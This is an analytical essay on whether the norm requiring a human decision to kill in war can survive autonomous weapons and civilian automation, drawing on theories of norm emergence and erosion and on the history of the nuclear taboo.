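# Can the norm against letting machines decide to kill survive the spread of automation?

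## The norm against machines deciding to kill, and why it may not last

Many governments, soldiers and citizens expect a human, not a machine, to decide to kill in war. This expectation is a norm, a shared view of what certain actors ought to do. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them, put the norm under strain. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states take decisions only by consensus. Over the same period, machines have taken on more decisions in civilian life, from driving cars to screening patients. It is an open question whether the norm can survive both developments.

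"Decides" is shorthand when applied to a machine. Software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires when the match is close enough. The norm does not depend on whether machines think.

### One attack, told three ways

Take an infantry company under fire from an artillery crew hidden beside a farm, twenty kilometres away.

Suppose the company answers with a remotely piloted drone. One soldier flies it by video link, another watches the sensor feeds, an engineer has prepared the explosive, and a commander looks at the picture and orders the strike. Both sides in Ukraine work roughly this way. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people for a single small drone to hit a target. A person has picked this gun and these men as the target, and the pilot can turn away if a child walks out of the farmhouse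 in the last seconds. Nobody sits in the aircraft, but a person still decides to kill, just as a rifleman would.

Now suppose that software finds the gun by searching hours of footage and intercepted signals, then recommends the farm to a commander as a target. Software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the formal decision to a person is called a decision-support system. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a commander in this position. A partner country's model has recommended a target with a confidence score of 0.94, and intelligence staff whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours building the file behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. The commander decides to authorise it without being able to fully check the material. The strike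 is clean, and the commander keeps thinking about it for six months.

In the last version of the example, the company launches a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. The operator enters a type of target, a box on the map and a time limit, then does nothing more. Forty minutes later the sensors register a match and the aircraft dives. It may hit the crew beside the farm, or another crew that has pulled in two fields away. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the core problem with autonomous weapons, because the surroundings trigger the attack and the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, moment or place. The launch and the strike can be far apart in both time and distance. Drawing on open sources, the political scientist Ingvild Bode reports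 in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) that the anti-personnel loitering munitions she and a colleague examined could stay airborne for between 15 minutes and six hours, with a range of 5 to 50 kilometres. In this version people still chose the target type and the area and decided to launch, but nobody decided to kill these particular men.

The same aircraft could serve in all three versions, so an observer can learn little from its shape. The Council on Foreign Relations counts a weapon as autonomous only if it selects targets independently, which excludes even a loitering munition if a person designated its target beforehand.

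Military writers describe the differences by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. The *Defense Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, sets out the usual scheme. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. This includes guided missiles that steer themselves towards a target someone has identified. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human "out of the loop", it selects and engages them without further human intervention. If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop doesn't attack, but one with a human on the loop does, so the second is already autonomous by the definition above.

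States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that these weapons were not yet in widespread development. Three months later, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to protect the victims of war, called them a reality that was spreading fast. The two statements probably differ largely because the organisations count different things. The ICRC's wording, weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", covers a good deal of older equipment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on the term as a critical gap exposed by the Pentagon's push for AI in weapons. CSIS would extend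 the term further, arguing that software which chooses targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator, because the lethal choice happens in the software. On that view, removing the human approval step from a decision-support system would make it a weapon.

### Two standards for the human role

Governments that want to keep people involved disagree on the wording. Campaigners and many states favour "meaningful human control", which means that people should understand an attack well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for it. How much is enough remains in dispute. According to The Cove, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025. The United States instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy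 in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The American formula does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Congressional Research Service explains why. It requires engineers to build the weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment. "Appropriate" is a flexible term, and a US government paper of 2018 stated that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. An officer can exercise judgment without manual control by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and all of that can happen before launch. The operator who drew a box around the farm may therefore have met the standard in full, provided she took appropriate care and followed the law of war and the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current text dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon,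 but the same text defines an operator as a person, so the change does little by itself.

Meaningful human control does not always require approval of each target, though. Boulanin and colleagues break human control down into several kinds of measures. A military can restrict the weapon's task, target type, area and running time, use it only where there are no civilians, and let the user supervise it and step in where necessary. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea might meet the standard even if nobody approves the individual shots. The two standards differ more over who decides how much control is needed. Boulanin and colleagues hold that the law already obliges the user to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them, and that ethics may require more where the targets are people. The American formula leaves more of the decision to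 the armed forces, case by case. British policy documents use language from both standards, and The Cove calls the American, British and NATO wordings "siblings".

### Why people hold the norm, and why others resist it

The argument from human dignity is that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a profile, and that a human who could have chosen not to kill should have weighed the decision first. The ICRC describes the concern as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, but does not seek a ban on all autonomous weapons.

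Responsibility is a separate worry. The law of war holds the commander who authorises a weapon accountable for its use. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for global affairs, object that no single commander can answer for what programmers, manufacturers, data suppliers and operators have jointly brought about. In 2019, states agreed within the CCW that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but they did not settle which human is accountable.

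The law of war also requires judgments that depend on the circumstances of each attack. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. A user who does not know when or where the weapon will strike has trouble making any of these judgments. In *Code and Conflict*, Minor (2025) adds the risk of unforeseen escalation. For example, two sides' systems could react to each other before any officer has understood what is happening.

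The first argument for letting machines decide is speed. Bode traces automated air defence to the 1960s, when navies concluded that human crews could not react in time to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The second is that a remotely piloted drone needs a continuous link to its operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. CSIS calls this dependence the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. CSIS also stresses the protection of soldiers. When Iran shot down a two-seat American fighter in April 2026, the rescue took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. That example supports removing people from aircraft, which remote control already does. It supports autonomy only when combined with the risk of jamming or the shortage of people to fly very large numbers of drones.

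The claim of greater precision is the most contested of these. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often make such promises, and that the most technologically advanced conflicts of recent years have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. Neither statement settles much, because the US paper is about what the technology can do, while the ICRC is describing what armies have done with it. An army can still use an accurate weapon on a badly chosen list of targets.

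Better technology would weaken some of these objections more than others. If machines became better than soldiers at telling a fighter from a farmer, the legal objection would lose much of its force and the argument from precision would grow stronger. The dignity objection would be unaffected, because it never rested on error rates. The responsibility objection would weaken somewhat, since it is fairer to hold people to account for using a more predictable weapon. The norm's prospects therefore depend partly on which objection actually motivates its supporters. A public that objects to autonomous weapons mainly because it distrusts the technology could change its mind quickly.

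### Whether there is a norm to lose

Scholars differ on how well established the norm is. Barbé and Badell's *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* treats human control over targeting as a fundamental norm. Boulanin and colleagues are more careful, finding an "emerging consensus" among states that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, but also a continuing debate over whether to turn that principle into a new norm at all. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Congressional Research Service used a much stricter test, counting only countries that have called for a pre-emptive ban, and its figure is about 30.

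Sceptics argue that the supposed norm is a preference, strongest among states that would give up little by following it, and that major military powers have not accepted it. The United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and senior defence officials have said it may be compelled to build them if its competitors do. Russia maintains that existing law already covers them. In November 2026, opposition from major military powers, including both countries, kept the CCW from opening treaty negotiations. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes states that have the technology as "reluctant to have their hands tied".

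Some evidence against the sceptics comes from the Pentagon. A former official whose office rewrote the American directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the department believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. An article in Lawfare also describes a "widespread misperception", inside and outside the department, that the directive bans certain weapons. Officials who believe in a ban that doesn't exist may be responding to a norm, or they may just be cautious and not have read the policy, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

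Separating a weak claim from a strong one resolves part of the disagreement. Almost every government accepts the weak claim, that humans must remain responsible for the use of force. The strong claim is that no machine may select and kill a person without a human decision about that attack, and several of the most powerful militaries have never accepted it. Bode describes the result as a norm with general agreement behind it but unclear substance. The strong claim could visibly fail, while the weak claim is likely to survive almost anything, because a government can keep professing it even as the human role shrinks to a few seconds at a screen.

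### Two ways the norm could fail

The first threat is that military use will erode the norm. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that standards of appropriate conduct form through how armed forces design and use weapons as well as through public debate. Bode later applied this argument to air defences, loitering munitions and decision-support systems, and concluded that decades of small design choices, which nobody intended as a statement about norms, have made reduced human control seem acceptable. Bode and colleagues (2023) observed that reported use of weapons that might qualify as autonomous was growing while talks on legal rules had stalled. Organisational commitment has grown since then. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans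 for an American command devoted to autonomous warfare.

A fair objection to the claim that the norm is eroding is that much of the older practice involved shooting at missiles. A navy that lets a gun fire at missiles by itself has not agreed to let it fire at people. The American directive draws a similar line, exempting operator-supervised defences against "materiel targets" from its special senior review. But the distinction between objects and people can fail in use. Bode notes that difficulties between operators and complex air-defence systems contributed to the downing of civilian airliners and to attacks on friendly forces.

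The other threat is that people who grow used to machines making serious decisions about them in civilian life may come to see nothing special in a machine that decides to kill. Bode and Huelss (2017) point out that a robotic vacuum cleaner already has autonomy in the basic sense, since its actions depend on what its sensors register and not on a fixed sequence, and that the same modest level of autonomy in a weapon already challenges the idea of appropriate human control. Familiarity with civilian machines might make such a weapon seem ordinary. But people might also keep distinguishing machines by what is at stake, as most now do with vacuum cleaners and missiles, in which case civilian automation would not affect the norm.

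The two threats should weaken the norm among different groups. If military use is the cause, acceptance of machines deciding to kill should grow first among the armed forces and governments that field autonomous weapons, and public opinion could stay hostile for years while practice changes. If acceptance carries over from other uses of automation, it should grow among civilians, most strongly among those who rely on automation most, even in countries that own no such weapons.

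## Theories of how weapons norms form, hold and erode

Military use can erode the norm only if repeated practice changes what people think is right, and civilian habits can weaken it only if attitudes carry over from one kind of decision to another. Political scientists have argued about such mechanisms since the 1990s. Most of the early work explained how norms arise, and work on how they fail is newer and more disputed.

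### How a norm spreads

The standard account is the three-stage life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) described in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, using women's suffrage and the laws of war as examples. In the first stage, emergence, committed individuals try to persuade governments that something widely accepted is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found what became the ICRC after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, and he and his colleagues then had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt it largely because their peers have. They want legitimacy and acceptance, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, just as hardly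 anyone now asks whether medics should have immunity in war.

The suffrage case shows how sharply the pace of adoption can change. Campaigners needed from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, and before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. About 48 countries followed in the next twenty years, even where nobody at home was pressing for it. Finnemore and Sikkink infer from cases like this that a cascade rarely starts before a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also needs the support of some "critical states", without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. For landmines, these were countries that made or used them. Not every critical state has to join, since the landmine norm spread without the United States.

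How far the norm against machines deciding to kill has progressed depends on what counts as support. A third of the UN's 193 members is about 64. Campaigners count 98 sympathetic states, well above that threshold, but only about 30 have called for a ban, which is less than half of it. The shortage of critical states is clearer. Bode and Huelss listed 22 governments that wanted a pre-emptive ban in November 2017, and none of the technology's main developers was among them. The norm seems stuck somewhere before the cascade, a stage many norms never reach.

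Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest a way to tell whether a norm exists, which is to look for people justifying what they do. They don't use behaviour itself as the test because they want to find out whether norms affect behaviour, and a definition that merged the two would make the question circular. In the 1990s, for example, the United States explained at length why it had to keep landmines in South Korea, which it wouldn't have bothered to do if nobody had thought mines were wrong. By the same test, the Pentagon's standard of human judgment for autonomous weapons is evidence for the weak claim about responsibility, but much poorer evidence for the strong claim about each attack.

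### Why states keep a norm they could break

Richard Price, who studied the chemical weapons taboo, and Nina Tannenwald, who studied the nuclear one, argue that a taboo both restrains a government's behaviour and shapes what kind of state it believes it leads. On this view, a "civilised" country doesn't gas its enemies, and a leader who contemplates doing so has to ask what the country would become. Often the question never comes up, because nobody involved considers the weapon an option. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly argue that liberal states follow liberal norms partly because their leaders take pride in being liberal.

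Price also denies that a weapon's cruelty explains the taboo on it. He holds that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that armies use freely, and that people's association of gas with poison, which was already forbidden, helped the prohibition. If he is right, autonomous weapons wouldn't have to be worse than artillery to become taboo. The taboo would depend more on what the weapons remind people of. Someone who associates a machine that picks its own victims with landmines will probably react differently from someone who associates it with driverless taxis, and people in civilian life are encountering many more driverless taxis than landmines.

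Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, argue that states give up weapons that are of little use to them and then credit their own restraint. A weapon is easy to renounce if it can drift back over the user's own trenches, as gas can, or if it invites retaliation in kind. Realists therefore predict that an army that expects to lose without autonomous weapons will not hold back on principle.

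The reply is strong where a weapon is useless, but the norm partly determines how useful a weapon is. An army that never expects to use a weapon doesn't train with it, write doctrine for it or spend money improving it, so the weapon stays awkward and looks useless to the next generation of officers. The informative cases are those in which a state abstained from using a weapon that would have helped, but even these are hard to interpret. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, faults recent research for sorting every explanation into "rationalist" or "normative". It argues that scholars have merged two separate rationalist mechanisms, cost and credibility, and have treated norms as fixed structures, ignoring the arguments people have about them.

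### How open challenges weaken a norm

The norm life cycle ends with everybody taking the norm for granted, so it offers little help with norms that people later abandon. In *Death to Norms* (2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter preferred Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn's explanation of decline. In their explanation, as summarised in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013), erosion starts when some actors break a norm and nobody punishes them. It is complete when people no longer describe the new practice as a violation.

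A later paper by Panke and Petersohn, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), uses six case studies to ask why some norms disappear when challenged while others only narrow in scope. In both outcomes, the challengers are stronger than the defenders. The outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its environment is. A precise norm dies when its environment changes, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable environment survives with a narrower scope.

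The norm against machines deciding to kill is vague and its environment is changing quickly, so its case falls between those two outcomes. It seems more likely to shrink, perhaps until it covers only the act of launching the weapon. Panke and Petersohn also found that states tend to challenge a norm through negotiation when it is part of an international regime or organisation, and through non-compliance when it is not. This norm has a negotiating forum but no treaty, so states may challenge it in both ways.

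Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think open dispute can be good for a norm, depending on what is disputed. They separate disputes over application, about whether a norm covers a given case and what it requires there, from disputes over validity, about whether the norm is right at all. Their example of a dispute over application involves the "responsibility to protect". UN members adopted this principle in 2005, and it holds that outsiders should step in when a state fails to protect its people from atrocities. France's foreign minister invoked it after a tropical storm hit Myanmar and the military junta refused foreign help. Other governments rejected that reading, and the argument left the principle more precise, with less doubt that natural disasters normally fall outside it.

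The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. The International Whaling Commission passed a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade no country was hunting whales commercially. The dispute later shifted from how to apply the ban to whether to have one. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider this kind of dispute more dangerous because it challenges the reason for complying. Once enough governments doubt that reason, they stop condemning violations, and eventually it becomes unclear what counts as a violation. They think a breach alone does less harm. An American violation of the torture ban might even strengthen the ban if Washington claimed a special exception or if other states condemned the violation.

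A decade later, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) reached much the same conclusion in *International Norm Disputes*, but added that disputes over how a norm applies must not become permanent. In their contemporary cases, challengers went on to attack the norm's validity when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly, while in the historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered more.

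That proviso is a problem for the norm on autonomous weapons. Most of the official argument since 2014 has been about the norm's application, such as which weapons count and how much control is enough. On this theory that argument should have been useful, but twelve years of it have not produced even a shared definition. The argument that machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do challenges the norm's validity, because it implies that leaving the decision to a machine could be right. A government that says its weapon preserves enough human judgment still accepts the norm, while one that says human judgment is the problem no longer does. The two positions can be hard to tell apart in diplomatic speech, since a state that rejects a popular norm has good reason to present its objection as a question of detail.

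In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue that talk of norm death is mistaken. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm requiring states to declare war. They found that each had become obsolete, that states had modified it, or that another norm had replaced it. They argue that a norm can survive a great deal of non-compliance because it belongs to a larger structure of rules that supports it.

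Percy and Sandholtz are probably right that counting violations is a poor way to measure a norm. But they consider a norm dead only when it no longer exists in any form, which is a very demanding test. If states modified the present norm until it required only that a human switch the weapon on, Percy and Sandholtz could fairly say it had survived, though nearly everyone who holds the strong claim would see it as defeated.

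### Erosion that nobody argues for

In all these accounts, somebody breaks or disputes a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process that requires neither, called the normalisation of deviance. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The designers had expected the rubber seals in the booster rockets to survive each flight undamaged. When hot gas eroded some of them, engineers studied the damage, found that a safety margin remained and classed it as an acceptable risk. Similar damage then looked normal, and accepting slightly worse damage meant stretching the standard only slightly. The engineers believed they were following the rules throughout.

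The same thing could happen in a targeting cell. Suppose officers are meant to spend twenty minutes on each target the software recommends. On a busy night one of them takes ten, and the strike goes well. Ten minutes becomes usual, then five. An officer who joins later, when ninety seconds is normal, may see nothing odd about it, and everyone can still truthfully say that a human approves every strike.

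Vaughan's evidence comes from one space programme and a technical standard, so it doesn't automatically apply to relations between states. Rival governments, journalists and courts watch armies from outside and can object to departures from a norm that insiders no longer notice. But they can object only to what they know about, and they can rarely tell how long an operator looked at a screen.

Vaughan describes how an agreed standard slips, while Bode and Huelss argue that armed forces can create a standard before the public has agreed on one. Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right and are debated in public, from procedural norms, such as efficiency, obedience and survival, which concern what works and what is proper inside an organisation. They argue that procedures can shape fundamental norms, whereas most research assumes that procedures put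 those norms into effect.

The process might begin when engineers design a weapon to react faster than a person can. Trainers would then teach operators to intervene only when something looks wrong, and this would become the competent way to do the job. Other armed forces would copy the system so as not to fall behind. By the time diplomats tried to define how much human control is enough, such weapons would already be in service, and their governments would be unlikely to accept a definition that condemned weapons they owned.

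Bode and Huelss support the argument with American drone strikes, which they say became an ordinary counterterrorism tool although their legality remained in dispute. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US". A single poll can't show that using drones produced the approval, since voters may have approved from the start. In a later article, *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) adds that repetition itself matters, because people come to regard what is normal as appropriate. She argues that such practices, some of which take place out of public view, can "silently erode" the existing order. They also fall short of customary international law, which requires a widespread practice that states believe the law demands or permits.

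The theory is open to the circularity that Finnemore and Sikkink tried to avoid. If practice is itself a source of norms, each new autonomous weapon seems to prove that the norm has changed, and it is hard to say what would count against the theory. One can test it by looking for effects beyond the practice itself. Governments might cite existing systems as proof that new ones are acceptable, or critics might stop objecting to a type of weapon they used to condemn. The theory doesn't have to predict decline, because procedural norms can also protect the human role. Bode and Huelss point out that armies are built around control and dislike giving it up, and that the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after investing considerably in them.

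### A threshold model

Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that nobody had a theory of why norms tip when they do. A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter offers one simple mechanism. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a collective behaviour, such as a riot, before that person joins too.

Suppose ten states are each deciding whether to field autonomous weapons that attack people, and each has a threshold, the number of other states that must field them first. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The state with a threshold of 0 goes ahead by itself. Every other state is waiting for at least two to go first, so adoption stops at one. To an observer, the norm looks solid because nine of the ten states respect it.

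If every threshold falls by one, except the first state's, which is already 0, the two states that were waiting for two others need only one. They adopt, which brings the total to three. That is enough for the states that now need two and three, which brings the total to five. The total then rises to seven, nine and finally ten, so a small change in willingness takes the group from almost complete restraint to none.

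Most of that change was unnecessary. If just one of the two states with a threshold of 2 drops to 1 and the other thresholds stay the same, all ten states still adopt, one after another. If every state except those two becomes more willing, nothing happens. The average level of comfort with autonomous weapons is therefore a poor guide to whether the norm is about to fail, because that depends on the threshold of the state next in line.

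The numbers are invented, so the exercise is not evidence about real governments. It counts every adopter equally, but a real state probably cares far more about its main rival than about a distant country. It also holds thresholds fixed, although a disastrous strike might raise them. The same arithmetic would also describe states joining a ban.

Still, the model helps identify the conditions under which civilian automation would matter. Some of a government's reluctance has to come from unease about delegation or fear of what others would think. If only cost or unreliable technology holds a state back, a more relaxed public won't change its policy. People also have to see a machine that brakes for a pedestrian and a machine that attacks a person as making the same sort of decision. Their change of mind has to reach the officials who buy and authorise weapons in the states next in line to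 adopt autonomous ones. Finally, good experiences with machines have to outweigh bad ones, because a fatal crash or a wrongly refused benefit could make people warier.

### Four routes from civilian life to weapons

Together, the theories suggest four ways automation in civilian life could weaken the norm. All four are hypotheses, and each needs different evidence.

The simplest theory is that familiarity changes norms. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that habit can change norms gradually and inadvertently, and Bode makes a similar point about normality. A fair test would compare heavy users of automation with otherwise similar people who avoid it. However, being used to automation in other tasks may not make people more accepting of machines that decide to kill, just as familiarity with kitchen knives has not made stabbing more acceptable.

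The norm could also erode through a shift in the burden of proof. A norm determines who has to justify their choice, and at present that is mostly the person who wants a machine to decide. If machines come to make clearly fewer mistakes than people at driving and diagnosis, a hospital that keeps a slower human check will have to justify it, and colleagues may ask the same of an officer who insists on approving each target. This could happen even if people remain uncomfortable with machines. It would also challenge the norm's validity, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider the more dangerous kind of challenge. Bode and Huelss expect that if autonomous weapons demonstrably reduced civilian deaths, armies and lawyers would come to see them as appropriate, though they doubt that the public would accept machines deciding about life and death. The argument also requires a fair comparison between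 machines and people, and wars produce no measure similar to an accident rate per kilometre driven.

Civilian usage could also blur the definitions. If "human oversight" of a car or a benefits system comes to mean that somebody could in principle step in, diplomats who borrow the phrase will adopt a weak standard. Bode and Huelss show how a definition can exclude weapons from concern. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". The weapons likely to appear in the near future can't do this, so the definition excluded them from the category that worried people. This is a dispute over how the norm applies, and it would narrow the norm without anyone rejecting it. But the ministry's definition didn't come from civilian usage, so evidence that civilian usage weakens the norm this way would have to show wording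 moving from civilian rules into military ones.

Cheap dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is the cause of erosion least related to attitudes. Consumer demand funds better cameras, chips and recognition software, which weapons makers can then buy. Bode and Huelss judged in 2018 that many existing weapons were arguably only a software update away from greater autonomy. A government that always wanted such weapons may now be able to afford them, which is the kind of cause realists recognise. The norm could remain popular but be violated more often, and on Panke and Petersohn's account it would erode if nobody punished the violations. The spread of the weapons is therefore poor evidence that anyone's moral views have changed.

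### Features said to make a weapons norm durable

The same theories, and the arguments between them, yield a short list of features that should help a norm against a weapon to last.

- A bright line, meaning a boundary simple enough that everyone can see when someone has crossed it. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective. Panke and Petersohn supply the warning that a precise norm can't bend when circumstances change. A rule that a person must approve each human target would be fairly bright, and "meaningful human control" is not.
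- Visible violations. Nobody can condemn what nobody can detect. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a loitering munition looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target. Bode and Huelss could not establish how easily South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun used on the border with the North, could switch to firing by itself.
- Low military value. This is the realists' condition, and autonomous weapons meet it badly wherever speed matters or jamming is heavy.
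- Powerful sponsors. American threats of trade sanctions did much to end commercial whaling in the 1980s, as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann note. The ban on autonomous weapons has no comparable patron. China announced in 2016 that it supported a binding protocol, but without defining the weapons it had in mind.
- A treaty with verification. Finnemore and Sikkink value written rules because they specify what counts as a violation and help states to coordinate their response, although women's suffrage spread without any. Inspectors of autonomous weapons would have to establish what a piece of software does in use, and the owner could change it the day after they left.

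## Nuclear weapons and the civilian atom

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear-armed states have fought many wars and lost some of them. From 1953, governments worked hard to make people comfortable with civilian nuclear technology, first in reactors and hospitals and later in explosions meant to dig harbours. If familiarity with a technology's civilian uses weakens the norm against its military use, the effect should be visible in the nuclear case.

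### Telling a norm from fear

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) argues that deterrence, the fear that the other side will strike back in kind, explains only some cases of nuclear non-use, although most people would give it as the reason. It can't explain why Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands, or why the Soviet Union didn't use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. It also doesn't explain why Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1991 attacked nuclear-armed states, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply.

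Tannenwald separated the norm from deterrence by choosing four wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without fearing nuclear retaliation: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf in 1991. She kept these cases when she expanded the article into a book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, in 2007. For each war, she examined what officials said to one another. If only material interests mattered, she expected them to talk about escalation, the supply of bombs and the usefulness of the targets. If a norm mattered as well, she expected them to mention it, either by warning that other people would disapprove or by treating the norm as a reason in itself ("we don't do things like this"). She also asked who had to justify themselves, the officials who wanted to use the bomb or those who didn't.

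In 1945, people who doubted that the atomic bomb should be used had to justify their position. The firebombing of cities had already removed most of the older limits on killing civilians, and the leaders who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it once it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. After the war, 80 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings. The taboo against using nuclear weapons therefore didn't follow automatically from their power, which everyone had just seen.

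### Eisenhower, Dulles and the "false distinction"

Five years later, during the Korean War, officials were already uneasy about using the bomb. A State Department officer warned in November 1950 that even if an atomic attack achieved the same military result as a conventional one, world opinion would react quite differently, because people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister rushed to Washington.

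The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, also had practical reasons not to use the bomb in Korea. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and worried that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald replies that officials who favoured using the bomb, such as General MacArthur and the weapons specialists, tended to think there were suitable targets, while those who opposed using it tended to think there weren't. American forces were also badly prepared to use atomic weapons on a battlefield, partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat them as ordinary arms. This argument is plausible, but it makes the Truman years hard to use as a test of the norm, since almost any military objection could then count as evidence for it.

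The evidence from 1953 is much better. Dwight Eisenhower became president that January and wanted to end the Korean War cheaply. Bombs were no longer scarce, since the stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187. His National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. In February his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and urged his colleagues to "break down this false distinction". In March Eisenhower agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on using them. He told his sceptical military advisers that the bomb was better value than conventional explosives and that they should judge it only on military costs and benefits.

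These men disliked the norm and were privately trying to persuade each other to abandon it. They had no reason to invent a constraint on themselves, so their complaints are strong evidence that one existed.

It is less clear whether the norm would have stopped them. In May 1953 the council approved a plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks collapsed. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. A few weeks later the Chinese accepted terms, for reasons of their own. Tannenwald admits that luck played a part. She claims only that the norm prevented casual use of the bomb and so left time for other things to happen, which seems about as much as the record supports.

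The campaign to make the bomb an ordinary weapon still failed. Using it would have been the best way to break the taboo, but doing so was already too politically damaging. Dulles conceded in March 1953 that the United States couldn't use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time, and concluded that it should try to change that opinion first. The effort had little success. European allies expected to be the battleground in a nuclear war. During the Korean War, officials from poorer countries had suggested that the United States would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. By 1958 Eisenhower was telling Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world, and half of American opinion, opposed their nuclear policy. The strategist Thomas Schelling later remarked that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, which Dulles had called false, was real because other people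 believed in it.

### From Vietnam to the Gulf

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons. It had plenty of warheads and suitable targets, such as ports, bridges and railways. The main material reason for restraint was the risk of a wider war with China, and the Joint Chiefs rated that risk lower than civilian leaders did.

In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, described several hypothetical weapons to planners at the State Department. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would produce only conventional effects on the target. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. Cohen expected some interest because he thought these weapons were more discriminating than ordinary bombing, but the planners unanimously opposed all of them. He concluded that the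 taboo was on setting off any nuclear explosive "in anger", regardless of its type or where it was detonated.

By the Vietnam War, the burden of proof fell far more heavily on those who would use nuclear weapons than it had in 1945. According to Cohen, anyone in the Pentagon caught thinking seriously about using them in Vietnam would soon be in trouble. In early 1968 the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options for relieving the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but officials in Washington quickly shut it down because they feared a leak.

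A plan drawn up for Richard Nixon in 1969, called Duck Hook, included the possible use of nuclear weapons on North Vietnam's supply routes. He cancelled it after huge antiwar protests. Tannenwald doubts that Nixon thought nuclear use was wrong. He held back because other people believed in the taboo, and she sees little reason to think he would have refrained if he could have used nuclear weapons secretly, the way he bombed Cambodia.

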